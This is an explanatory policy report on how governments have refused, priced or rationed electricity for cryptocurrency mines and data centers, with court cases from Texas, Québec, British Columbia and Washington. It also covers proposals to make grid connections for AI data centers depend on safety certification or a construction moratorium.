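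### The federal survey that miners stopped

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects the federal government's energy statistics, tried to get similar information from cryptocurrency miners in 2024. It had clearer authority to ask than a governor does when sending a letter, but it lost because of the procedure it used.

Early that year the EIA ordered dozens of mining companies to report their electricity use every month for about six months. Companies that refused risked fines of more than $10,000 a day. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires an agency to publish its plan for such a survey and take public comment for 60 days. The agency then needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget, with another period for comment. The EIA used an emergency procedure that let it skip both comment periods.

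The law lets an agency bypass the normal process only in limited circumstances, such as when following it would probably harm the public. The EIA argued that a rising bitcoin price was encouraging miners to use more power and that cold weather had already strained the grid. The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued in federal court in Texas in February 2024.

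The judge temporarily blocked the survey the next day, finding that the EIA's facts probably did not justify an emergency. The judge also accepted that miners could suffer harm that a later ruling could not undo, because they could not recover the cost of complying and might have to hand over proprietary information. About a week later the EIA settled, agreeing to destroy the answers it had received and start again with the normal public comment period.

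The ruling was preliminary and left open whether the federal government can require miners to report their electricity use. The EIA's mistake was to treat a growing industry as an emergency when it could have planned an ordinary survey. Texas now faces a similar objection because it introduced its community questions by letter and on short notice. But the miners could keep their machines running while they sued, whereas a developer that sues in Texas may have to wait for power while the case goes on.

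The EIA's annual survey of utilities does not provide this information because it records electricity sales to broad groups, such as residential, commercial and industrial customers, without showing data centers separately. In June 2026, FERC suggested a duty to disclose duplicate requests, which would help planners predict demand but would reveal little about how existing data centers operate.

Texas had already passed a law to collect much of the information the EIA wanted. Senate Bill 1929, passed in 2023, required cryptocurrency mines above 75 megawatts to register by February 2025. Under a rule from the Public Utility Commission of Texas, miners must report their location, owners, form of business and electricity demand every year, and the commission shares this information with ERCOT. Before adopting the rule, the commission took comments from miners, utilities and ERCOT.

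### Reporting without a threat to the power supply

The European Union has a general reporting requirement that is not tied to the grid connection. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity must report their energy and water use, renewable power and reuse of waste heat to a European database each year. The threshold is one-thousandth of the imagined campus's demand, so the requirement covers many sites too small for Texas to ask about.

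The EU rule also covers data centers that are already operating, and it requires them to report every year. Texas can delay a new project, but once ERCOT has let it switch on, the audit gives the state no similar way to demand next year's water figures. EU member states can penalize operators that fail to report, but an operator keeps its electricity supply while it disputes the reporting form. The Texas water board's experience suggests that how well such a duty works depends heavily on the size of the penalty and whether anyone enforces it.

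California legislators tried to make disclosure a condition of a business license. Assembly Bill 93 would have required a data center to give its water supplier an estimate of its water use before applying for a license, and to report its actual use when renewing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements without knowing how they would affect businesses and consumers. Each renewal would have given California another chance to ask for information, which a one-time grid connection does not provide.

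A state can attach disclosure conditions to a tax break more freely than a utility can refuse service, because nobody has a general right to a tax break. In February 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania announced standards for data centers that included transparency toward local communities. Developers that met them would gain access to state support such as tax credits and faster permitting.

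DLA Piper reports that Texas expects its sales tax exemptions for data centers to cost $3.3 billion across 2028 and 2029, up from about $15 million across 2014 and 2015. Texas could require annual reports from every company that claims the exemption, including those whose data centers are already running. A company could avoid reporting by giving up the exemption, but few would do so just to keep their water use private.

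### Secrecy and security

Companies often try to keep a project secret long before they apply for power. They ask local officials or landowners to sign nondisclosure agreements, and they may buy land through companies with unfamiliar names. The Texas Tribune reports that developers in Texas can use both methods to hide the details of their deals from the public. Secrecy can stop landowners from raising prices and rivals from learning where a company plans to expand, but it can also leave residents unaware of a project until much of it is settled.

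A nondisclosure agreement generally does not excuse a company from giving a regulator information the law requires. The governor's demand for ownership details could therefore reveal to the state who is behind a shell company. Residents would learn the name only if the state published it.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argues that its members must protect proprietary information in a competitive business. Its vice president of state policy suggested that agencies combine the answers and remove names before publishing them. The EU similarly publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual data centers confidential.

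A water planner can use combined figures to estimate how much the industry will need across a large region, but they are much less useful to a town that wants to know whether one data center will strain its wells. Senator Charles Perry of Texas told officials that there would be no confidentiality on water use, because companies were "asking for a public resource". His argument is strongest for water and public money, where a company takes something that others also need or pay for. It is weaker for the names of suppliers or the details of construction contracts, which ERCOT can check without publishing.

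A separate objection to disclosure is that it could threaten security. When journalists asked for the registrations that cryptocurrency mines had filed under Senate Bill 1929, the Public Utility Commission refused to release them. The attorney general's office, which reviews such refusals, largely sided with the journalists in May 2025, finding that the commission had not shown how the records would reveal particular weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The commission then sued the attorney general, arguing that terrorists could use the information to plan attacks on the grid, according to The Texas Tribune (2025).

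Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, saw some merit in the commission's concern, because large mines can change their demand quickly and now help balance the grid. But he and the energy economist Ed Hirs both favored publication, pointing out that anyone can look up information about power plants, which are more obviously critical to the grid. Their comparison is persuasive for a facility's name, owner and approximate size, but it does not show that the state should publish wiring diagrams or the controls for disconnecting a site remotely.

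Neither objection gives a company much reason to withhold the information from ERCOT. ERCOT needs to know a site's expected demand to keep the grid stable, and it can refuse to connect a company that will not provide this figure, even if ERCOT keeps it confidential. Requiring the company to publish the information is more intrusive, and the company might also challenge that requirement as compelled speech, in which the government forces someone to speak.

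However, companies cannot be sure that their filings will stay confidential. The dispute over the mining records shows that the attorney general can overrule the commission when it wants to protect information. Pillsbury, a law firm that advises developers, tells clients to prepare for disclosure of ownership, incentives and resource use while protecting commercially sensitive information where the law allows. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by listing in a statute which answers the state will publish.

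## Have governments refused or rationed power according to what the computers are for?

Yes, Québec and British Columbia stopped connecting new cryptocurrency mines, and a public utility in Washington State charged miners more and put them in a slower queue. Miners challenged the rules in British Columbia and Washington and lost, largely because judges accepted that the mines created unusual costs or risks for the electricity system. Governments have since begun to ration power among data centers too. They favor projects that promise jobs, clean energy or domestic data storage, but no government is known to have judged applicants on the safety of their AI.

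### Québec's rules for blockchain computing

Cryptocurrency miners run computers that compete to solve mathematical problems. Solving one validates transactions on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and earns the miner new coins. Electricity is one of their biggest expenses, so cheap hydroelectric power attracted many miners to Canada.

By June 2018 Hydro-Québec, Québec's publicly owned utility, had received requests for more than 18,000 megawatts, according to Mondaq's *Hydro-Québec's New Framework for Digital Currency Miners*. It could not serve them in order of application without endangering the grid's reliability. In July the Régie de l'énergie, the province's energy regulator, approved a deterrent rate, according to Langlois' *Cryptocurrency Mining*. In April 2019 the regulator created a separate customer class for blockchain computing.

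The class covers any site with at least 50 kilowatts of equipment dedicated to mining or maintaining a cryptocurrency for pay. That threshold is one ten-thousandth of the imagined 500-megawatt campus's load, so the rules reach operations that would fit in a garage. Because the class depends on what the computing is for, two rooms of machines could draw the same power at the same hours and pay different rates if only one of them validates blockchain transactions.

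Applicants have to declare how they will use the electricity, because the rate depends on the use. Hydro-Québec's *Conditions related to cryptographic use applied to blockchains* allow the utility to refuse a connection request that omits required information or contains errors. Customers also need permission before changing how they use their electricity. Miners must pay the entire cost of their connection before work starts, without the allowances that other customers can receive.

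Mines must also accept interruptions, under terms listed in Hydro-Québec's *Modifications proposées au tarif pour usage cryptographique appliqué aux chaînes de blocs* (2026), which compares the existing rate with proposed changes. On two hours' notice, the utility can make a mine cut its demand to 5 percent of its highest level in the past 12 months. It can do this for up to 300 hours a year, or about 3.4 percent of the time. Power used above the limit costs one Canadian dollar per kilowatt-hour.

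A cryptocurrency mine whose demand recently peaked at 20 megawatts would have to drop to 1 megawatt when notified. If it kept running at full power, it would pay C$19,000 an hour in penalties, compared with a normal energy charge of about C$865. Few miners would earn enough in an hour to justify the difference, and a mine can stop and restart without losing much except the coins it would have earned.

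A miner might try to avoid all this by claiming to run an ordinary data center. If Hydro-Québec discovers the mining within five years of switching on the site, the customer must pay the full cost of the connection. An honest miner pays that cost anyway, so the charge does little more than take back what the miner saved by lying. The energy price is a stronger deterrent. Large miners pay 4.324 cents per kilowatt-hour for authorized consumption and 18.767 cents for anything else. Over a year at full power, the 20-megawatt mine would owe about C$33 million at the unauthorized price, compared with C$7.6 million at the authorized one. Hydro-Québec has proposed raising the unauthorized price to 50 cents.

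The province has also limited the total power available for blockchain computing. Hydro-Québec set aside 300 megawatts, to be awarded first through a request for proposals, with any remainder going out in order of application. The Régie suspended the second process in January 2023. Any new mining project of at least 50 kilowatts now needs the Québec government's authorization, according to Hydro-Québec's *Rate CB*, so a miner can meet every technical requirement and still be refused.

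### British Columbia's pause and the *Conifex* case

British Columbia went further in December 2022 and stopped new cryptocurrency mining connections for 18 months. The cabinet ordered the provincial utility commission to release BC Hydro, the publicly owned utility that supplies about 95 percent of the province's electrical service, from its duty to serve new mines. Two of the four projects named in the order belonged to Conifex Timber, a forestry and power company that wanted to build 150-megawatt computing sites at Salmon Valley and Ashton Creek. BC Hydro removed both from its queue in January 2023. A smaller Conifex project, which was further along, kept its place.

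Conifex asked the courts to strike down the order. According to the B.C. Court of Appeal's *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025), the company made three main arguments:

- The order required undue discrimination, because it denied power on the basis of how customers would use it.
- It contradicted a central purpose of the province's utility law, which is to enforce the duty to serve.
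- The commission could release a utility from its duty to serve only after a hearing, and the cabinet had ordered it to act within ten days without one.

The trial judge dismissed the case in February 2024. He read the law as forbidding different treatment of customers with similar patterns of electricity use, and found that no existing BC Hydro customer resembled a large cryptocurrency mine, which runs almost around the clock. Together, the mining requests would have used 16 million megawatt-hours a year, enough for 1.5 million of the 2 million homes BC Hydro served.

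The appeal court agreed in March 2025. At 95 percent utilization, Conifex's two sites would have consumed about 2.5 million megawatt-hours a year, more than twice as much as BC Hydro's largest existing customer site. The utility had not planned for this demand, which could have forced it to build new supply and raise everyone's rates.

Conifex answered the cost argument by arguing that, under BC Hydro's tariffs, a new industrial customer pays for the upgrades it needs, and the utility doesn't have to connect it unless the system can cope. But those tariffs dealt mainly with the cost of connecting to and using the transmission system, and the court accepted that demand on this scale could still make power scarcer and more expensive for other customers.

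The court distinguished a customer's pattern of electricity use from its personal characteristics. In 2017 the commission had refused a special rate for poor households because their poverty did not affect the cost of serving them. It had earlier approved one for ships plugged in at port, whose electricity use was unusual. Conifex also cited older Canadian cases in which judges struck down both higher water rates for distilleries and bylaws that cut off water to a rendering plant because of its smell. BC Hydro replied that nobody in those cases had tried to justify the different treatment by the cost of service. The cases are still unhelpful precedents for a utility that wants to refuse a customer because the public dislikes its business.

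But the court also upheld the order on a broader ground. The commission must follow the rules against undue discrimination, but the cabinet may direct it for wider policy reasons as long as the order fits the objectives of the utility law. Those objectives include meeting the public's present and future energy needs and carrying out the government's energy policy. The court rejected the complaint about the missing hearing because the law requires the commission to obey a cabinet direction despite the law's other provisions. Governor Abbott had no comparable statute to support his letter to the Texas commission.

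The court decided only whether the cabinet's reading of its powers was reasonable, not whether the pause was wise. The trial judge had also said that a complete moratorium, unlike a pause, would need new legislation. In May 2024 the legislature gave the cabinet explicit power to regulate electrical service to cryptocurrency mines, and in June the cabinet extended the pause by 18 months.

By then Conifex had changed its plans. It told BC Hydro in May 2024 that the two sites would serve AI customers instead of mining, and argued that its connection requests didn't need to change. The court left that dispute to the utility commission. If Conifex was right, the sites would need as much power for AI as for mining. A government that refuses miners because of their electricity use will find it harder to explain why it connects AI data centers with the same demand.

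### Higher rates for miners in Grant County

Grant County, Washington, has some of the cheapest electricity in the United States. Cryptocurrency miners began asking its public utility district, a local government body run by elected commissioners, for power in 2017. The district's average load was then 600 megawatts, and it said the miners had requested 1,500 megawatts. Miners disputed that figure, and formal applications came to 313 megawatts.

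In August 2018 the commissioners created a customer class for "evolving industries". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Renewed Motion for Summary Judgment* (2020) describes the three risks that the district used to decide who belonged in it:

- **Regulatory risk:** a change in the law could make the industry unviable.
- **Business risk:** customers might shut down because their income depends on one unproven product.
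- **Concentration risk:** the industry could account for so much demand that its failure would hurt the utility. The district would start to assess this once existing and requested loads passed 5 percent of its total.

The class was designed for cryptocurrency miners, though it did not mention cryptocurrency. The district phased in higher rates for the class over three years. Northwest News Network reported that they would reach 7.9 cents per kilowatt-hour for large mines and 13.7 cents for small ones. The district also split its queue in two and dealt with traditional customers first.

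Blocktree Properties and other miners sued in December 2018 and asked for an injunction to stop the increase. Their expert argued that data centers, polysilicon makers and agricultural businesses posed similar risks but stayed in cheaper rate classes. He also calculated that the new rate was 31 percent above the cost of serving miners, while households paid 30 percent less than it cost to serve them.

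The judge in *Blocktree Props., LLC v. Pub. Util. Dist. No. 2 of Grant Cnty* (2019) refused the injunction in March 2019. She found that the miners had built their comparison from different traits of different industries, and suggested that none of those industries had produced a sudden wave of requests like the one that led the district to act. The district had also pointed out that miners could move easily, because they needed few workers or natural resources, and that a fall in cryptocurrency prices could leave it with unpaid bills.

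The judge accepted the district's cost forecast, which assumed 200 megawatts of new cryptocurrency mining. That demand would require the district to upgrade its transmission system by 2021 instead of 2026, wear out local equipment faster and leave the district exposed if miners moved away. Washington law presumes that a utility's rates are reasonable and requires only a practical basis for them, not mathematical precision. FERC demanded stronger evidence when it rejected a similar rate class for miners in 2024.

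The miners who were already customers had a further grievance because they had arrived before the rush. The district had considered leaving them on their old rate but decided that this would not hold up legally, because customers in the same class must be treated equally. The judge thought this reasoning had some merit. Québec, by contrast, let miners with service or written agreements before June 7, 2018, keep the amounts of power they already had.

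In March 2020 the judge dismissed the miners' federal claims for good. She found that the rate did not favor local companies over outsiders, and that miners had no constitutional right to a particular price. A year later, in *Cytline, LLC v. Public Utility District No. 2 of Grant County*, the federal appeals court affirmed the result but corrected her by holding that customers of public utilities in Washington do have a due process right to rates that are not arbitrary. It found that the district had respected that right by giving notice, holding 11 public hearings and taking comments.

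Neither court made a final ruling on whether the rate was discriminatory under Washington's utility law. The judge found in 2019 that the miners would probably lose that argument. Once no federal claims remained, however, she dismissed the state claims without deciding them, which left the miners free to refile them in state court.

The district's worry about volatility turned out to be reasonable. Grant PUD's *Federal judge dismisses cryptominers' suit* reported that miners' demand in the county had declined after the bitcoin price fell. Some of the district's reasoning would now also apply to AI. In 2019 a sudden rush of requests set miners apart from data centers, but data centers have since produced much larger rushes, as in Texas. The argument about mobility is weaker for a company that has spent billions of dollars on a building and its chips.

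### Rationing power among data centers

Some governments now choose among data centers much as Québec chose among cryptocurrency miners. These governments differ in who chooses, what counts in an applicant's favor and what a rejected company can do about it.

| | Who decides | Main criteria | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | BC Hydro, under provincial rules | Benefits to the province, including economic gains, First Nations participation and data sovereignty | Judicial review |
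| Québec | The minister responsible for energy | Grid capacity, effect on rates, economic, social and environmental effects | Judicial review |
| Ontario | The provincial government, through regulations | Requirements set by regulation, with jobs, growth and domestic data among the stated aims | Judicial review, plus any appeal the regulations allow |
| Singapore | Two government agencies | Energy efficiency, green energy and economic contribution | Judicial review |
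| Ireland | The grid operator, applying the regulator's policy | Location, matching generation or storage, renewable supply | Complaint to the regulator, then the courts |

In judicial review, a court considers whether officials acted lawfully and fairly. It does not usually decide which project deserved the power, so a company has little chance of winning if its only complaint is that it scored lower than its rivals.

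**British Columbia** announced in October 2025 that it would permanently ban new cryptocurrency connections and make data centers compete for a limited supply of power. It set a target of 300 megawatts for AI and 100 megawatts for other data centers every two years, and BC Hydro opened the first competition in January 2026. Older industries such as mining and natural gas do not have to compete. The imagined campus would need more power than the total on offer, and Conifex's two sites would use the entire AI share. The province now has to decide which computing counts as AI, although an AI data center and a conventional one can have similar effects on the grid.

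**Québec** has controlled large connections of every kind since 2023, when a law released Hydro-Québec from its duty to serve new projects of 5 megawatts or more unless the minister approved them. That November, the government gave 956 megawatts to 11 projects. Demand was far greater. The Régie de l'énergie's *Liste des pièces du projet R-4333-2026* (2026) lists a Radio-Canada report whose headline gives a figure of more than 150 requests for 30,000 megawatts. The minister can choose between a factory and a data center based on which would do more for the province. A utility normally has much less discretion.

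Hydro-Québec also wants to put data centers in their own customer class. In its application to the Régie, Hydro-Québec (2026) described its blockchain rate as a pioneering example of pricing electricity by use and said other jurisdictions had since copied it. New data centers above 5 megawatts would pay about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly double what other large customers pay (The Canadian Press, *Hydro-Québec proposes doubling electricity rates for energy-hungry data centres*, 2026). Existing ones would reach that price over five years.

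The cabinet supported the plan with two decrees about its economic, social and environmental aims. In April the Régie asked for arguments that did not depend on the decrees, as Hydro-Québec (2026) acknowledged in its reply. That request became more important in October, when opponents of the new rates filed a Superior Court decision on the decrees and a letter about their annulment. Hearings resume on December 7. Much as the courts did with miners, the Régie will have to consider whether data centers differ enough from other large customers to justify a separate rate.

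The Logic argued that Québec's case against cryptocurrency miners could apply almost word for word to AI data centers, since both employ few people once construction ends. The comparison is fair on jobs, but a province might still prefer AI because it expects AI to benefit other local businesses more. A minister can better defend that judgment about industrial policy than a utility can.

**Ontario** passed the Protect Ontario by Securing Affordable Energy for Generations Act in 2025. It stops utilities from connecting the data centers it covers unless the centers meet requirements set by regulation. The government said it wanted to favor projects that create jobs and keep data in the country. Leaving the criteria to regulations lets ministers change them quickly, but a developer planning a site several years ahead cannot be sure which rules will apply when it is ready to connect.

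**Singapore**, which has little land and few renewable resources, paused new data centers in 2019. It has since released capacity through competitions run by its Economic Development Board and its Infocomm Media Development Authority. The first awarded about 80 megawatts to four applicants in 2023. Applicants had to show that the whole site would use no more than 1.3 times as much energy as its computers alone. A second competition, launched in December 2025, offered at least 200 megawatts, and possibly more for projects using new sources of green energy. Because applicants compete for a limited amount of capacity, none starts with a right to be connected.

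**Ireland** lets any company that meets its terms apply, with no such contest. Data centers used more than a fifth of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid around Dublin is especially crowded. Under a policy the energy regulator adopted in December 2025, a new data center must provide on-site or nearby generation or storage that can match the power it requests. It must also obtain renewable electricity from new Irish projects equal to 80 percent of its annual use, though it has several years to reach that level. The grid operator considers whether the location has spare capacity. The cost of matching generation will deter many companies.

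### How EU law limits the choice

Ireland has less freedom than Singapore or the Canadian provinces because it must follow the European Union's 2019 Electricity Directive. The directive requires grid operators to give customers access on published terms, applied objectively and without discrimination. An operator may refuse access if it lacks capacity, but it must give reasons based on objective criteria that are technically and economically justified, and the customer must be able to dispute the refusal. The national regulator normally has two months to decide a complaint, and its decision must be open to appeal before an independent body.

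Non-discrimination rules allow a regulator to treat data centers differently from other customers if it can show a relevant difference, such as their size, constant demand or rapid growth in one area. Ireland's requirement for matching generation follows directly from its concern about running short of power. The renewable requirement is less directly connected to grid capacity, but the directive allows governments to impose public service obligations on electricity companies for environmental protection as well as security of supply. Those obligations must be clear, transparent and non-discriminatory.

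How far the right of access extends is also somewhat uncertain. In *Sabatauskas*, a 2008 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that the access rule in an earlier version of the directive did not cover the physical connection to the grid. Governments therefore had some freedom to decide which network a customer should connect to, but they had to use objective and non-discriminatory criteria and could not refuse connections arbitrarily.

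EU governments also cannot copy British Columbia's method. The directive requires energy regulators to be independent and forbids them to take direct instructions from the government on their regulatory tasks, although they must still respect general policy guidelines. A cabinet therefore could not order the regulator to stop connecting one industry within ten days. It would need a law that complies with the directive.

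A regulator can still consider what the electricity is for. In 2024 the Dutch regulator adopted a framework that let grid operators move some projects up the queue, including those that relieve congestion and those that serve public safety or basic needs such as housing. The framework ranks customers by their value to society, but only where the grid is too full to serve everyone. A refusal based on an AI model's test results would be much harder to justify under the directive, because those results don't affect whether the grid has room.

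### Has any scheme scored AI safety?

No government is known to have scored applicants for electricity on AI safety, transparency about their models, or whether they accept legal liability for harm. The criteria in British Columbia, Québec, Singapore and Ireland concern energy, the environment and benefits to the local economy or community. Ontario's law allows other requirements, but the government's stated aims are also economic.

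Data sovereignty, which British Columbia and Ontario both value, comes closest to a condition on the computing itself. It concerns where data is stored and which country's laws apply to it. A developer could fully satisfy it while training a dangerous model, or fail it despite being careful because most of its customers are foreign.

British Columbia's separate allocation for AI also requires applicants to say what kind of computing they plan to do. Hydro-Québec has asked customers about blockchain use for years and charges those who answer falsely. But cryptocurrency mining is a single, well-defined activity, and a utility can classify a mine without judging how responsibly its owner runs it. To score AI safety, officials would have to compare developers' testing and safeguards, which no electricity regulator has yet tried.

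## Could a power connection carry conditions about AI safety?

A utility could put questions about AI safety on its connection form, but it lacks the expertise to judge the answers. The most complete proposal of this kind, from 2026, would have a specialist authority judge them and the utility act on the result. The proposal offers options for further study and doesn't set a size threshold or a penalty.

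### Disclosure, verification and access

An operator applying for power for a very large site would have to say whether its computers will train frontier models (the most advanced ones), run finished models for users (inference), or do ordinary cloud computing. It would also have to name the owners and major customers, identify any foreign parties with access to the computers, and describe the site's safety and security standards.

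A competent authority, such as an AI or cybersecurity regulator, would check these claims through audits, logs of computer use and evidence of how the developer tests its models. The utility would need to know only whether the site had passed. In many places, utilities already wait for a local inspector to approve a new building's wiring before they switch on its supply.

The result would then affect the site's power connection or its terms. The strictest version would refuse a connection to any site that failed. Milder versions would give a site that passed more capacity, an earlier place in the queue, a lower price, permission to expand, or protection from routine curtailment. A developer could forgo these benefits and still get power, so the milder versions would put less pressure on it, but they would also do less harm if the authority made a mistake.

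Another option in the proposal is to cut power to dangerous AI systems in an emergency, but this would need separate legal powers and could shut down unrelated services in the same building.

The main argument for such conditions is that a government cannot oversee AI projects it doesn't know about, and a request for power reveals the large ones early. The conditions could also back up other controls, since someone who smuggles chips past an export ban still needs power to run them. But power conditions and other controls can fail together, because a company willing to mislead an AI regulator would probably mislead its utility too.

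### A 300-megawatt site with two tenants

Suppose a landlord signs a contract for 300 megawatts. It leases 200 megawatts of space to an AI developer, which installs 100,000 chips that each draw 2 kilowatts, including cooling. A cloud company takes the other 100 megawatts and rents its computers to hundreds of customers.

The utility offers two rewards. Tenants that answer the form truthfully get 10 percent off the charge for their capacity. The AI developer gets its first 100 megawatts when the site opens and the rest once an AI regulator certifies its safety practices. The form might work like this:

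| Question | Who knows the answer | Who checks it | Cost of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site, and who rents it? | Landlord | Utility, from deeds and leases | The project loses its place in the queue |
| Will the site train frontier models? | AI developer | AI regulator, from logs of computer use | The developer repays its discount |
| How does the developer test and secure its models? | AI developer | AI regulator or an approved auditor | The developer loses its certificate and its second 100 MW |
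| Who are the cloud company's largest customers? | Cloud company | AI regulator, from billing records | The cloud company repays its discount |

The landlord can answer only the first question from its own records, so all three companies would have to sign the form.

Losing the discount would be a much smaller penalty than being denied the second 100 megawatts. At $15 per kilowatt per month, the developer's 200 megawatts cost $36 million a year, so the 10 percent discount is worth $3.6 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate AI developers, counted a developer as "large" only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. For a developer that barely met that threshold, the discount would be about 1 percent of its yearly AI spending. Few developers would change how they test a model to keep it. Withholding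 the second 100 megawatts would leave 50,000 chips idle, which would be $2 billion of equipment if each chip cost $40,000.

If the AI developer moves out after four years and another takes over its space and machines, the meter still shows 200 megawatts and the landlord still pays the bill, but the certificate describes the company that left. The rules would have to require the landlord to report the new lease, and the new tenant to file its own answers before it received the same terms. Québec offers a partial precedent, since a customer's connection costs can change if Hydro-Québec later finds undeclared blockchain computing at the site.

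A change inside the cloud company's space would be harder to notice. If the company rented most of its computers to a startup that trains a frontier model, the lease and the load could stay the same, and the landlord might never find out.

### What the cloud company can see

The cloud company would know about the startup because it bills the startup for computing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed that cloud companies keep records of their large customers, verify those customers' identities and activities, report to the government where the law requires it, and in some cases deny computing power to customers that break the rules. Banks do similar work under anti-money-laundering laws.

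Heim and colleagues concluded that a cloud provider could probably tell large-scale training from inference and measure how much computing a customer had used, mostly from information it already holds, such as bills and basic data on how its hardware is running. The provider could not tell what data went into a model, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hoped further research would let customers prove such facts without revealing their secrets.

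For the 300-megawatt site, this would largely solve the problem of what the landlord doesn't know. The cloud company would report directly to the AI regulator whenever a customer's use passed a set amount, so the landlord would not have to monitor anyone. Customers could try to stay below that amount by splitting their work among several providers, so the regulator would have to combine the reports.

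The method is weaker for the AI developer because it runs its own machines and would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues wanted the same duties to apply to companies that supply their own computing, so that a developer could not avoid them by claiming it had no customers. That would close the legal gap, but a regulator or auditor would still have to check the developer's records.

A 2023 US executive order called for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A state that wanted such reports from its data centers would therefore have to require them itself or wait for Congress to do so.

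### Megawatts and dangerous models

Even a perfect record of a site's electricity use would not show what its models can do. If each of the developer's 100,000 chips performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they perform 10²⁰ a second and would reach 10²⁶ in a million seconds, or about 12 days. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) gives 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a frontier model in the July version of the bill.

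A developer could therefore use the same site to train about 30 such models in a year, or use it only to answer users' questions and train none. More efficient chips or better algorithms would let the developer do more with the same power. A developer could also run a dangerous model trained elsewhere on a small part of the site.

Megawatts can still help decide which developers to question, even though these facts rule them out as a measure of danger. A tax office similarly uses income to decide which returns to audit, without assuming that every high earner has cheated. A power threshold would be useful if most of the developers that matter exceed it and the form is easy for everyone else to complete. It would still miss dangerous models that need little computing.

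If the form applied only to sites of at least 100 megawatts, it would cover the example site, but a developer could avoid it by spreading its work over several smaller ones. A threshold of 10 megawatts would make that harder, but would also cover many more data centers that have nothing to do with frontier AI. The regulator could reduce the problem by adding up the megawatts at all the sites one developer uses, which again requires the tenant's name and not just the landlord's.

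### Who would judge the answers?

A utility's engineers can check whether an electrical transformer will overheat, but they aren't trained to judge whether an AI model could help someone attack a computer network. Their employer also earns money by selling power to the company under review. Certification by an AI regulator would deal with both problems, because the regulator would decide what counts as adequate testing and the utility would check only that the certificate was valid.

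This arrangement needs a regulator with the authority and staff to issue certificates. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting the risks of its models. A utility in one of those states might ask a developer for proof that it had complied with the state's law. That proof would show that the developer had published its plan and filed its reports, but not that its models are safe.

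Outside auditors could supply some of the missing expertise. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. But an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked for mandatory, independent audits. They argued that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes.

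The need for a certifier is a problem for the whole idea, because a utility has nobody to rely on where no AI regulator exists. Where a regulator can already fine developers or block their models, a power condition only adds a second penalty for the same offense. That might still be worthwhile, since a developer waiting for 100 megawatts may fear delay more than a fine. But it would also punish the developer's landlord, which would lose rent because of its tenant's conduct.

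Officials could misuse this authority. A government that can see which customers use which data centers could use the information to watch its critics, and one that decides who gets electricity could favor companies it likes. To limit these risks, the 2026 proposal recommends clear thresholds, confidential reporting, time limits and review. Companies would also press for vague categories and generous exemptions, and the resulting form could take time to complete but reveal very little.

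### Keeping the answers current

A developer may apply for power before it has bought its chips or planned the models it will train. Its answers about safety testing would then be promises about work it has not begun. By the time the 300-megawatt site opened, the developer might have changed its methods, and over the next year it could train dozens of models that nobody had planned when the landlord signed.

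One remedy is to certify the developer's procedures instead of its models, because procedures change more slowly. A regulator could check that the company tests every frontier model before using it, has people with the authority to stop a release, and reports serious incidents. But a company can follow good procedures and still miss a dangerous ability.

The developer could also be required to renew its certificate every year and to notify the regulator when it starts a training run above a set size, installs many new chips or takes on a major new customer. Data centers in the European Union already report their energy use every year, so regular reporting would not be a new kind of burden, though these reports would cover more sensitive information.

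Renewal needs a penalty that still works after the utility has switched on the supply. Cutting off the whole site would punish the cloud company too. Withdrawing a discount would be simple but, as the example shows, probably too weak. Refusing more capacity falls between the two, but it would matter only to a developer that wanted to expand. If a developer already had all the power it needed, a fine from the AI regulator would be more effective than anything the utility could do.

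### A halt on all new AI data centers

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to use data centers as leverage in a much blunter way. Their bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls the halt a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity".

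The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid to cool its hardware. This second test depends on equipment, so nobody has to find out what the computers are doing. It applies to buildings with several occupants, so if the 300-megawatt site had such equipment, the moratorium would stop work on all of it, including the cloud company's part.

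Two things must happen before construction can resume. First, Congress must pass one or more laws that together ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers benefit from the economic gains of AI, through policies that prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth with the public.
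- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs. Affected communities can approve or reject them.

Second, one of those laws must expressly end the halt. The halt has no expiry date, and no agency can lift it because the safeguards are satisfactory. A law that dealt only with AI safety would not meet the bill's terms, however strong it was. These terms would have political force but could not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the halt with an ordinary law and ignore the rest of the list.

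Lifting the bill's halt thus depends on Congress rather than the companies. A developer that tested its models thoroughly would have to stop building along with one that tested nothing, and neither could restart by improving. The halt therefore lacks the certification scheme's reward for good conduct, but it avoids the scheme's hardest tasks, because no official has to judge a model or trace a tenant. It would also give the industry a strong reason to want federal safeguards passed quickly.

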